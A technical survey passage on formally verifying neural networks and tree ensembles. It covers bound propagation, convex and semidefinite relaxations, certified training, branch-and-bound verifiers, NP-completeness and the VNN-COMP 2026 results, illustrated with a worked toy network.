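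α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains networks. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any moment without endangering soundness (rounding errors aside). The zonotope above reached −0.25 at once only because its lower line has the fixed slope u/(u − l), which for h1 happens to be 0.5. If the weight of h2 were −1 instead of −2, the best slope would be 0.25 and the bound 0, while the zonotope would still give −0.25. The right slope for a unit depends on what the later layers do with its output, so no rule that looks only at l and u can always find it.

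Linear bounds settle many cases that intervals leave open. One is the earlier claim with b = −0.1 and radius 0.15 around (0.75, 0.25), where z lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Since z is always positive there, h1 = z. The upper line for h2 is 0.5·(z − 0.2), which gives y ≥ z − (z − 0.2) − 0.1 = 0.1. This bound is the exact minimum of y, and because it is positive, the approval is stable.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) describe this kind of propagation in *Closing the Loop* as exact at weighted sums and inexact only at nonlinear functions. They add that optimised slopes make it competitive with linear programming, a slower general method for optimising under linear constraints. It also runs efficiently on graphics processors. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that it scales to networks with millions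 of neurons.

### The limit of treating neurons separately

Better lines cannot prove stability in the unit-square example. The smallest convex region containing the graph of an unfixed ReLU is a triangle, bounded above by the upper line and below by the lines h = 0 and h = s. Linear programming can use both lower edges at once. At z = 0, however, the triangles still allow h1 = 0 and h2 = 0.25, which gives a score of −0.25. Optimising α had already reached that value, so no combination of these triangles can improve on it.

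Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the best relaxation of this kind exactly, on image classifiers with both ordinary and robust training. The exact solutions hardly narrowed the gap between the number of inputs a verifier can prove robust (a lower limit) and the number that withstand an attack (an upper limit). The gap therefore came mainly from the relaxation rather than from the fast methods for solving it approximately.

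In the toy network, the inputs of the two ReLUs are z and z − 0.5, so the possible pairs form a line segment. Limiting each input separately discards the fact that they always differ by 0.5 and replaces the segment with a rectangle. The rectangle includes impossible pairs such as (−1, 0.5), and the lines must hold there too. Chiu and colleagues call this kind of error geometric loss.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a tighter single-neuron method that treats each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it and the limits on that sum's inputs. This method can exclude points that the triangle allows, but it does not help here because it still permits h2 = 0.25 at x1 = x2 = 0.5.

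### Relaxing several neurons together

The joint constraint 2·h2 ≤ h1, which holds for every z between −1 and 1, solves the toy problem. Substituting it into the score gives y ≥ 0.25, which is the exact minimum and proves stability. The constraint fails at the impossible corner of the rectangle, so analyzing h1 and h2 separately could not have produced it. Multi-neuron relaxations search for inequalities of this kind.

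Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even a relaxation that handles all the neurons of each layer jointly and optimally gives inexact bounds for some networks, and that its error can be arbitrarily large. In their example, the first layer can output the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). Any convex region that contains both pairs also contains the midpoint. The rest of the network takes a pair (u1, u2) and computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 on every pair the first layer can output but 0 at the midpoint. The relaxation therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0, although the true minimum is 1. The toy network avoids this problem because only a weighted sum follows its ReLUs.

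Mao and colleagues also show that exact answers can be recovered by dividing the input region into suitable pieces or by rewriting the network with extra neurons that leave its function unchanged. Rewriting is not enough for relaxations that handle one neuron at a time, because no ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation alone.

In practice, choosing which neurons to combine is the more pressing problem, because the number of candidate inequalities grows quickly with group size. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, consider 4 inequalities for a group of two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. Their method picks two or three neurons from one layer, based on an estimate of how much the output bounds depend on them, and uses ordinary linear bounds for the rest. They added it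 to the verifier Marabou and compared it with DeepPoly bounds and with their own version that builds joint constraints for nearly all neurons. They ran each method on 344 stability queries about handwritten digits, with a limit of 235 minutes per query.

| Initial bounds | Queries solved | Average time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly, one neuron at a time | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint constraints for a few neurons | 301 | 619 s |
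| Joint constraints for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

The method with the most constraints solved the fewest queries because it often ran out of time. The exception was a network with softmax and multiplication units, where it solved all 36 queries and the selective method solved 29. The average times are hard to compare because each covers a different set of solved queries. All three runs also used case splitting after computing the initial bounds, so the counts measure how much a complete verifier benefits from better bounds, not how often the bounds alone are enough.

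### Semidefinite relaxations

Another approach, semidefinite relaxation, keeps track of products between neurons. The equation h = ReLU(s) is equivalent to three conditions: h ≥ 0, h ≥ s and h·(h − s) = 0. The last one contains products, which linear programming cannot handle. The relaxation introduces a matrix with one entry for the product of every pair of variables. In an exact solution, this matrix has rank one, meaning that every entry is the product of two numbers from a single list. The rank condition makes the problem hard, so the relaxation drops it and requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, a weaker condition that still restricts how the products relate to each other. The problem is then convex, and standard solvers can bound its optimum.

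Maleki and colleagues compared linear programming with a semidefinite relaxation on a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 500 units, where every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.1. Linear programming certified 12.31 percent of the test images, and the semidefinite relaxation certified 86.15 percent. An attack showed that at most 90 percent could be certified. But the semidefinite method took 329 minutes per image on a six-core processor. At that rate, the standard test set of 10,000 images would take more than six years. The classifier had also been trained with a semidefinite bound, which probably favours that method.

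Their own relaxation imposes the condition only on selected two-by-two blocks of the matrix. It certified 52.31 percent of the images and took about 19 seconds per image. They also ran the methods in sequence for each rival class, using the slow one only where faster ones failed. This kept the certified share at 86.15 percent and cut the average time to 45 minutes.

The table of products grows with the square of the number of neurons, and Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit of semidefinite methods at about 10,000 neurons. To avoid solving one large problem, they use semidefinite reasoning to derive better linear bounds for each layer, then propagate those bounds as CROWN does. This helps most when changes are measured by ℓ2 (straight-line) distance. The limit then applies to the total size of a change instead of the change per pixel, so the perturbation set is a ball. If the inputs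 to a layer of 2,500 ReLUs form a ball, limiting each input separately replaces the ball with a box whose corners are 50 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

For one adversarially trained image classifier, at an ℓ2 radius of 32/255, α-CROWN certified 0.5 percent of images and an earlier semidefinite hybrid certified 9 percent. The new method certified 39.5 percent, or 49 percent with case splitting. Attacks put the upper limit at 63.5 percent. Without splitting, the new method took about 25 seconds on average, compared with 2.5 seconds for α-CROWN, but this is still far less than hours.

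*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) tightens the standard semidefinite relaxation by requiring every entry in the table to be non-negative, since products of non-negative numbers cannot be negative. On random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, their solver matched the exact answer in 95 percent of queries. Solving the relaxation directly ran out of memory on a network with eleven layers of eleven neurons. The faster solver they propose can get stuck at a suboptimal point, where the value is not a valid bound. They therefore need a second calculation to confirm optimality, and for now this is also a semidefinite problem of the original size. Whether the relaxation stays this accurate on larger, trained networks is an open question.

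### Using the bound as the training loss

All the methods so far take the network as given. Certified training changes the network so that simple bounds suffice. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low score compared with its rivals. For robustness, the relevant quantity is the worst loss over the perturbation set. Adversarial training estimates it from below, by searching for a harmful change and training on the result. Certified training estimates it from above, by putting the verifier's lower bounds on the margins into the loss. If Lᵢ is the lower bound on the margin over rival class i, the loss is

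log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−Lᵢ)).

For the toy network on the unit square, where everyone should be approved, the interval bound of −0.75 gives a loss of 1.14. The true worst case, a score of 0.25, gives 0.58. Training can close the gap by changing the network as well as by raising its scores. If the weight of h2 goes from −2 to −0.4, the interval bound becomes 0 − 0.4·0.5 + 0.25 = 0.05, which is enough to prove the property. But the score now keeps rising up to z = 1, whereas before it fell after z = 0.5. If that fall matched a real pattern in the data, for instance that applicants with high z default more often, the new network cannot reproduce it. Large weights of opposite sign make a network more flexible but loosen its interval bounds, so training against the bounds tends to reduce accuracy.

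Surprisingly, intervals work better in training than tighter relaxations. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* cites two earlier findings that help explain this. Tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise, and training on intervals produces networks on which interval bounds are more accurate.

Training on the interval loss alone restricts the network more than necessary, so recent methods combine it with adversarial training. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss on an attacked image. SABR computes interval bounds only on a small box around an attacked image. Neither method's loss is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, but verification remains sound because a verifier checks the trained network separately.

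The distillation paper's method, AD-CERT, adds a teacher network that has been adversarially trained. The new network learns to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean versions, while the interval loss keeps the new network's bounds tight. On one benchmark, lowering the weight of the interval loss from 0.05 towards 0.0005 steadily increased ordinary accuracy. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then fell sharply.

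### Certified accuracy on image benchmarks

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves stability. The AD-CERT results from June 2026 cover three standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 8/255 equals eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. All figures except the radius are percentages.

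| Dataset | ε | Teacher's accuracy | AD-CERT accuracy | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.47 | 99.25 | 98.55 | 98.53 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.43 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

On digits, the guarantee barely reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network correctly classifies barely half of the unaltered photographs, 20 points fewer than its teacher, and has a certificate for about a third. Certified accuracy is low at this radius mainly because the networks are inaccurate and often fragile, rather than because the bounds are loose. Attacks succeed on about 32 percent of the images that the network classifies correctly, or 17 percent of all test images. Less than 1 percent of all test images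 are classified correctly but have neither a successful attack nor a proof, so a better verifier could raise certified accuracy by less than a point.

The teachers are more accurate and, at most radii, resist attacks better, but α,β-CROWN could not verify any of the first ten images for any of them within 1,000 seconds per image. A network may be robust on many inputs even if no one can prove it. Ten images are a small sample, though the result was the same for all five teachers.

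Networks with other components can do better. SortNet's architecture guarantees that its outputs never change faster than its inputs. It certifies 40.39 percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with an ordinary accuracy of 54.84 percent, but does worse than AD-CERT on the other four rows of the table.

Progress on ReLU networks has been uneven. Well-tuned plain interval training certifies 35.28 percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, only half a point less than AD-CERT, although its ordinary accuracy is five points lower. At 2/255, AD-CERT's improvement is larger, from 55.99 to 65.08 percent. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue that such comparisons mislead because they report only one trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy for each method. They searched automatically for the best settings across the whole range of trade-offs and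 often improved on the published results of older methods, which made recent advances look much smaller, especially at larger radii. SABR was generally stronger where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was the priority.

These networks are easier to verify mainly because training leaves fewer unfixed ReLUs. Fixed ReLUs add no error to linear bounds and need no case splitting, so the choice of verifier matters much less. Maleki and colleagues tested digit and photograph classifiers with four kinds of certified training, at radii no larger than those used in training, and found that the results of their relaxation and α,β-CROWN were within three percentage points of each other.

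The advantage can disappear beyond the training radius. One of their digit classifiers, trained for changes of up to 0.1, had a certified accuracy of 94.33 percent at that radius. At 0.15, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory, and their method certified only 8 percent of the images, although 32 percent withstood the attack.

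## Settling undecided cases by splitting

The toy network with b = 0.25 approves everyone in the unit square, but bounds that treat its two ReLUs separately give a lower limit on the score no higher than −0.25. Checking the cases z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 one at a time solves the problem, and together they cover every applicant.

- If z ≤ 0, both ReLUs are off, so y = 0.25.
- If z ≥ 0, then h1 = z. The input of h2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the upper line for h2 is 0.5·z, and y ≥ z − 2·0.5·z + 0.25 = 0.25.

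The two cases cover the whole square and both give y ≥ 0.25, which proves the property. Branch and bound repeats this step as often as necessary, computing a bound for each part and splitting the part again if the bound is inconclusive. Given enough time, it settles every undecided case for a ReLU network with a proof or a counterexample.

### The branch-and-bound loop

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) presents the method as a loop over a list of subproblems. The list initially contains only the original problem.

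1. Take a subproblem off the list and compute a lower bound on the score over it.
2. If the bound is above zero, this part contains no violation, so drop it and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, find the input where the bound is lowest and run the real network on it. If the real score is zero or less, stop, because this input is a counterexample.
4. If the real score is positive, split the subproblem in two, put both parts on the list and return to step 1.

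If the list is empty, the property holds everywhere. Step 3 takes almost no computation, because the bound is linear in the inputs and its minimum lies at a corner of the box. For the toy network with slope α = 0, the bound was −0.5·z − 0.25, which is lowest at the corner (1, 0). The real score there is 0.25, so the corner is not a counterexample and the verifier has to split.

The loop must end if it splits on ReLUs. Each split fixes one more ReLU as on or off, so a network with n ReLUs allows at most n splits in a row. Once all are fixed, the network is a single linear function on that part, and linear programming finds its exact minimum. The worst case is 2ⁿ parts, but most branches end much earlier. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* reports α,β-CROWN search trees of 163 to 2,535 nodes on five image classifiers. A binary tree with 2,535 nodes has 1,268 end points,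 fewer than the 2,048 on-off combinations of just eleven ReLUs.

The same paper found that the lower bound nearly always rises with each split. In four of the five networks, it never fell along at least 97 percent of the paths from the original problem to an end point, compared with 72 percent in the fifth. The bound can fall because α,β-CROWN searches for new slopes after each split and may find worse ones. Since falls are rare, the paper's method fixes several ReLUs at once and searches for the depth at which proofs start to succeed, without bounding every level before it. This reduced the average verification time by 17 to 30 percent on 500 problems.

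A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the unit square at x1 = 0.5 proves the left half immediately, because z is at most 0.5 there and h2 is off. The right half has a lower bound of about −0.08 and needs another cut, at x2 = 0.5. That makes three parts, compared with two for the split on z. The number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and cutting each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks, according to its developers' description in Ladner and colleagues.

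Which ReLU is split affects the size of the tree. Li and colleagues rank neurons by the error of their upper line at the false alarm from step 3, weighted by their influence on the score. They report smaller trees and shorter running times than with established rules. In their example, two neurons have equal influence. The input of neuron A ranges from −2 to 18, and that of neuron B from −4 to 4. If the false alarm occurs where A's input is 8 and B's is 0, A's upper line gives 9, an error of 1, and B's gives 2, an error of 2. Splitting B therefore removes twice as much of the error that blocked the proof, but a rule that picks the widest range would split A. *Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose the neuron.

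### Carrying a split into the bounds

The proof at the start of this section used the fact that z ≥ 0 also limits the input of h2. Bound propagation does not use this fact automatically, because it calculates bounds over a box of inputs, and the half of the square where z ≥ 0 is a triangle. Akinwande and colleagues note that a simple split on a neuron may therefore fail to tighten the bounds.

In the toy network it can even loosen them. After the split, h1 = z is exact. But if the verifier still bounds the input of h2 over the whole square, it gets the old range from −1.5 to 0.5 and the old upper line, 0.25·(z + 1). The resulting lower bound, y ≥ 0.5·z − 0.25, falls to −0.75 at z = −1, a point that the split was meant to exclude.

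β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues published in 2021, solves this with a method called Lagrangian relaxation. Suppose the verifier needs a lower bound on a linear function g over the part of the box where z ≥ 0. It picks a number β ≥ 0 and minimises g − β·z over the whole box. Wherever z ≥ 0, this expression is no larger than g, so its minimum is a valid lower bound on that part. For the lower limit on the input of h2, the expression is

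(z − 0.5) − β·z = (1 − β)·z − 0.5.

With β = 0, the minimum over the square is −1.5, as before. With β = 1 it is −0.5, which is exact. The upper line for h2 then becomes 0.5·z, and the bound on the score rises to 0.25.

Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune β by gradient ascent together with the slopes α. The alternative is to solve a linear program for every subproblem, but Li and colleagues point out that such solvers typically run on CPUs, which slows down a verifier that bounds thousands of subproblems in parallel on a GPU. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a violation and uses the splits to tighten the limits on hidden neurons. The team says, in a description reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues, that this can cut the running time by more than half on one class of control problems.

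Splitting the toy problem on h2 instead of h1 makes β unnecessary. With h2 off, y = h1 + 0.25, which is at least 0.25 because h1 is never negative. With h2 on, h2 = z − 0.5 and h1 ≥ z, so y ≥ 1.25 − z, which is at least 0.25 because z never exceeds 1. Both calculations hold on the whole square.

### Cutting planes and learned clauses

Basic branch and bound treats each branch independently, so it may rule out the same impossible situation thousands of times. Cutting planes and learned clauses are two ways to reuse these results in other branches.

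A cutting plane is a linear inequality that the real network always satisfies but that excludes some of the impossible values the relaxation allows. The joint constraint 2·h2 ≤ h1 from the previous section is an example, and adding it proves the toy property without splitting. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* describes how BICCOS, a component of α,β-CROWN, turns logical implications in the search tree into cutting planes that tighten the bounds on the original problem, which reduces the number of splits.

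Clause learning comes from solvers for Boolean formulas. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) represents each split as a variable that is true if the ReLU is on and false if it is off. In the toy network, r1 and r2 are the variables for h1 and h2. If h2 is on, z is at least 0.5, so h1 must be on too. A solver that tries "h1 off, h2 on" finds that no input allows this and records the clause "r1 or not r2". Whenever it later switches h1 off, it can switch h2 off too without computing any bounds.

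The savings grow with the number of splits. Suppose a solver has fixed 20 ReLUs and finds that no violation is possible, and that only three of them are needed to show this. A clause that forbids the combination of those three settings applies to all 131,072 settings of the other 17.

NeuralSAT, developed by Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen at George Mason University, is built around this idea. A Boolean solver picks on-off settings and learns clauses from the ones that fail, while bound propagation checks whether a setting could contain a violation. Its developers stress that, unlike many rival tools, it needs no tuning for individual problems.

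### Origins in Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

Branch and bound for neural networks grew out of two older ways of encoding a ReLU as a choice between two linear cases. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. SMT solvers combine a Boolean search over cases with a specialised procedure for a field such as linear arithmetic. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It lets the equations h = ReLU(s) fail temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU only if repeated repairs fail. Its successor is Marabou, the verifier that Shmuel and Katz extended with joint constraints.

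Mixed-integer programming optimises a linear function when some of the variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU whose input s lies between l < 0 and u > 0, it adds a variable d that is either 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ s
h ≤ u·d
h ≤ s − l·(1 − d)

With d = 1, these conditions reduce to h = s and s ≥ 0. With d = 0, they reduce to h = 0 and s ≤ 0. If d may take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions allow exactly the triangle from the previous section. A mixed-integer solver first solves this relaxed version by linear programming, then splits on a d that comes out as a fraction. This is also branch and bound, but each bound takes longer to compute than in β-CROWN. Rudy Bunel and colleagues described this shared structure in 2018. α,β-CROWN still uses a mixed-integer solver for some smaller networks.

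Results on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks give a rough measure of progress. The benchmark has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, and 186 claims about them. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 claims within a limit of 116 seconds each. Faster hardware accounts for part of the gain.

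### Why the problem is NP-complete

Any Boolean formula can be turned into a ReLU network such that finding a violation amounts to solving the formula. Take

(a or b) and (not a or not b),

which is true when exactly one of a and b is true. The network has two inputs, a and b, which range from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and two outputs:

p1 = ReLU(1 − a − b)
p2 = ReLU(a + b − 1)
y1 = 1 − p1 − p2
y2 = ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(2b − 1)

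If both inputs are 0, the first clause is false and p1 = 1. If both are 1, the second clause is false and p2 = 1. When each input is either 0 or 1, y1 therefore equals 1 exactly when the formula is true. The other output, y2, rules out inputs between 0 and 1. Its two terms for a add up to 0 when a is 0 or 1 and to a positive number otherwise, and likewise for b. The verifier searches for an input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0, and it can find only (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two solutions of the formula.

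Without y2, the encoding would fail. For example, adding the clauses (a or not b) and (not a or b) makes the formula impossible to satisfy, but at a = b = 0.5 none of the four clauses would be evaluated as false.

A formula with c clauses and v variables needs c + 2v ReLUs in this construction, so the network is hardly larger than the formula. A method that verified every ReLU network quickly would therefore also solve every Boolean formula quickly, along with thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. This makes the search for a violation NP-hard. It is also no harder than solving formulas, because linear programming can quickly confirm that a violation exists if we know which ReLUs are on there, so the problem is NP-complete. In general, there is no such quick check that a network has no violations, and a proof may have to go through exponentially many cases.

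NP-completeness describes the worst case over all networks and doesn't imply that any particular trained network is hard to verify. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark in the annual verification competition uses the same type of encoding for 100 random formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable, with up to 100 variables each. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, yet four tools solved all 100 problems within 100 seconds per problem. Two others, NNV and n2v, found solutions to all the satisfiable formulas but could not prove that any of the others were unsatisfiable.

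Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. One of the smallest networks in the 2026 competition, with 275 parameters, helps to check whether a controller keeps a drone stable. Two tools settled all 80 claims about it, but PyRAT, which came third overall, proved none of the 68 true ones. On VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, PyRAT proved 15 of 18 claims. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites an existing network so that more ReLUs are unfixed. The new network computes the same function but is harder to verify.

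### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 had 13 entrants. Its regular track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 claims, and an extended track added 245 more. Entrants chose among rented Amazon machines of equal cost, and most took one with a 24-gigabyte graphics card. The table shows ten of the regular benchmarks and the number of claims that α,β-CROWN settled in each.

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Claims | Settled |
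|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | drone control | 275 | 80 | 80 |
| SafeNLP | classifies sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| ViT | classifies photos (transformer) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| MalBeWare | detects malware | 0.1–1.5 million | 150 | 150 |
| CORA | classifies digits and photos | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 152 |
| Traffic signs | recognises road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 36 |
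| CIFAR-100 | classifies photos, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet | classifies photos, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| VGG-16 | classifies large photos | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

In each benchmark, the organisers scale the points for individual claims so that the best tool gets 100. They then add the scaled scores to produce the final ranking, with a maximum total of 2,400. Scaling stops SafeNLP, which supplies almost a third of all claims, from dominating the result.

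| Rank | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 |

Bright settled more claims than NNV and CORA but ranked below them because it entered fewer benchmarks. NeuralSAT lost all its points on SafeNLP because of the heavy penalty for wrong answers. It settled 963 claims there correctly but also gave 86 answers that the organisers counted as wrong. Vibecheck was new, created in two months by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Vibecheck combines most of the techniques described above and had no incorrect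 results. In the extended track, the same three tools took the top places.

Of the 209 regular-track claims that α,β-CROWN left without a correct verdict, 190 come from five benchmarks of image classifiers: ViT (77), CIFAR-100 (40), CORA (28), TinyImageNet (23) and a new one called Challenging Certified Training (22). Konstantin Kaulen assembled the new benchmark from his earlier test of six certified-trained networks. It has 60 claims, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in that test. This time α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, and Vibecheck settled 33.

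For several of these benchmarks, the designers had removed images that a basic bound could verify, so the results do not come from a random sample of images. On the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, the tools found 36 counterexamples, but no tool produced a proof.

Vision transformers pose an additional problem because they contain softmax functions and products of neurons, which do not consist of linear pieces. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can still split the range of a neuron's input and fit tighter lines to each part. But no number of splits makes a curve exactly linear, so the argument that the search must end no longer applies.

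α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 transformer claims, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200. Ladner and colleagues do not explain this result, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools, because its designers had filtered out images for which an attack found a counterexample. ACT's result also lowered α,β-CROWN's score on this benchmark to 61.5. That accounts for most of the 56 points that α,β-CROWN fell short of the maximum, and a single incorrect result on another benchmark accounts for nearly all the rest.

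### Compared with 2025

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when it settled 2,575 regular-track claims, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample, according to Kaulen and colleagues. The 2026 total of 3,164 is 23 percent higher, but the track had also grown from 16 benchmarks to 24. All 16 returned, some in revised form. Seven others, including the vision transformers and VGG-16, moved up from the extended track, and Challenging Certified Training was new.

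In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 549 claims on the eight added benchmarks. On the other 16, it settled 2,615 of 2,709 claims, only 40 more than the year before, but these benchmarks leave little room for improvement. The rankings below α,β-CROWN, the winner, changed more. PyRAT, third in 2025, moved ahead of NeuralSAT, which had been second, and both finished behind Vibecheck. The number of ranked tools rose from seven to thirteen.

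### Verifiable networks and deployed models

The networks in the competition are much smaller than the models behind most well-known AI products. The two vision transformers have two and three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 photos correctly. Their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, has 86 million parameters, over 1,000 times as many. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion, over 1,000 times as many as VGG-16, the largest network in the competition. Developers have since released even larger language models. No tool in the competition comes close to proving anything about a whole model of that size.

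SafeNLP shows how researchers work around this limit for text. Sentence-BERT, a language model, converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The verifier analyses only the small network. A proof covers every point in a box around known rewordings of a sentence, but it does not guarantee that Sentence-BERT will place a new rewording inside the box.

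VGG-16 was a leading image classifier in 2014. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it, but some of those claims allow changes to only a single pixel. The gap between research and practice is much narrower for networks with few inputs. Engineers designed the ACAS Xu networks, which have 13,000 parameters each, for use in aircraft.

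## Exact verification of decision trees and tree ensembles

Tree ensembles are commonly used for tabular data about people, and *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) cites studies in which they outperformed deep neural networks on tabular data. Trees are also easier to reason about than networks. An ensemble divides the input space into finitely many boxes, each of which limits every feature separately (for example, 0.5 < x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.3), and its output is constant on each box. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) uses this property to check models of ground movement against physical rules.

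### From one tree to many

Each test on the way to a leaf has the form xᵢ ≤ k or xᵢ > k, so the inputs that reach a leaf form a box. To check stability at x, a verifier compares the perturbation set with every leaf's box and collects the labels of the leaves whose boxes overlap it. With an ℓ∞ limit, the perturbation set is also a box, and two boxes overlap exactly when their ranges overlap in every feature. The check is therefore exact and takes at most 100,000 range comparisons for a tree with 1,000 leaves and 100 features.

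This shortcut fails for ensembles. Suppose that two boosted trees both test x1, and that the ensemble approves an applicant if the sum of their outputs is above 0:

Tree 1: −1 if x1 ≤ 0.5, otherwise +2
Tree 2: +2 if x1 ≤ 0.6, otherwise −1

The sum is 4 when x1 is above 0.5 and at most 0.6, and 1 everywhere else, so the ensemble approves every applicant. A verifier that adds each tree's lowest output gets −2, so it can't prove this. The −2 combines the leaf for x1 ≤ 0.5 with the leaf for x1 > 0.6, and no applicant reaches both. Interval arithmetic made the same kind of error with the two ReLUs of the toy network.

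An exact verifier has to consider combinations of leaves, one from each tree, whose boxes share at least one point. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these are impossible, but the number of possible ones can also grow exponentially. If 20 trees each test one feature that no other tree uses, all 2²⁰ combinations (more than a million) can occur. Verifying tree ensembles is NP-hard in general, as it is for ReLU networks.

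Early verifiers used mixed-integer programming. According to the lateral-spreading paper, a later method was faster because it turned the task into a search for cliques (sets of nodes that are all connected to each other) in a graph. Each leaf is a node, and an edge connects two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a set overlaps, all the boxes share a point, so some input reaches all the leaves in a clique with one leaf from each tree. In *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*, Gisolfi (2022) instead translates voting ensembles into Boolean formulas and passes them to a SAT solver.

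### How Silva searches the combinations

Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, describe the algorithm behind Silva, the verifier that Ranzato and colleagues later used for fairness. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Enclose the perturbation set in a box.
2. In each tree, find the leaves whose boxes overlap this box.
3. Combine the scores on those leaves into a lowest and a highest possible score for each label. Rule out a label if another label's lowest score is above its highest.
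4. If only the expected label is left, this box is settled. If the expected label has been ruled out, every input in the box is a counterexample. Otherwise, split the box along the leaves of the next tree and return to step 2 with each piece.

Splitting along one tree after another is equivalent to stacking the trees. Each leaf of the first tree becomes the root of a copy of the second, and so on, until one huge tree represents every combination of leaves. Silva can skip any part of this tree where step 4 has already determined the label. Like neural network verifiers, it uses a form of branch and bound, but it splits on leaves instead of ReLUs.

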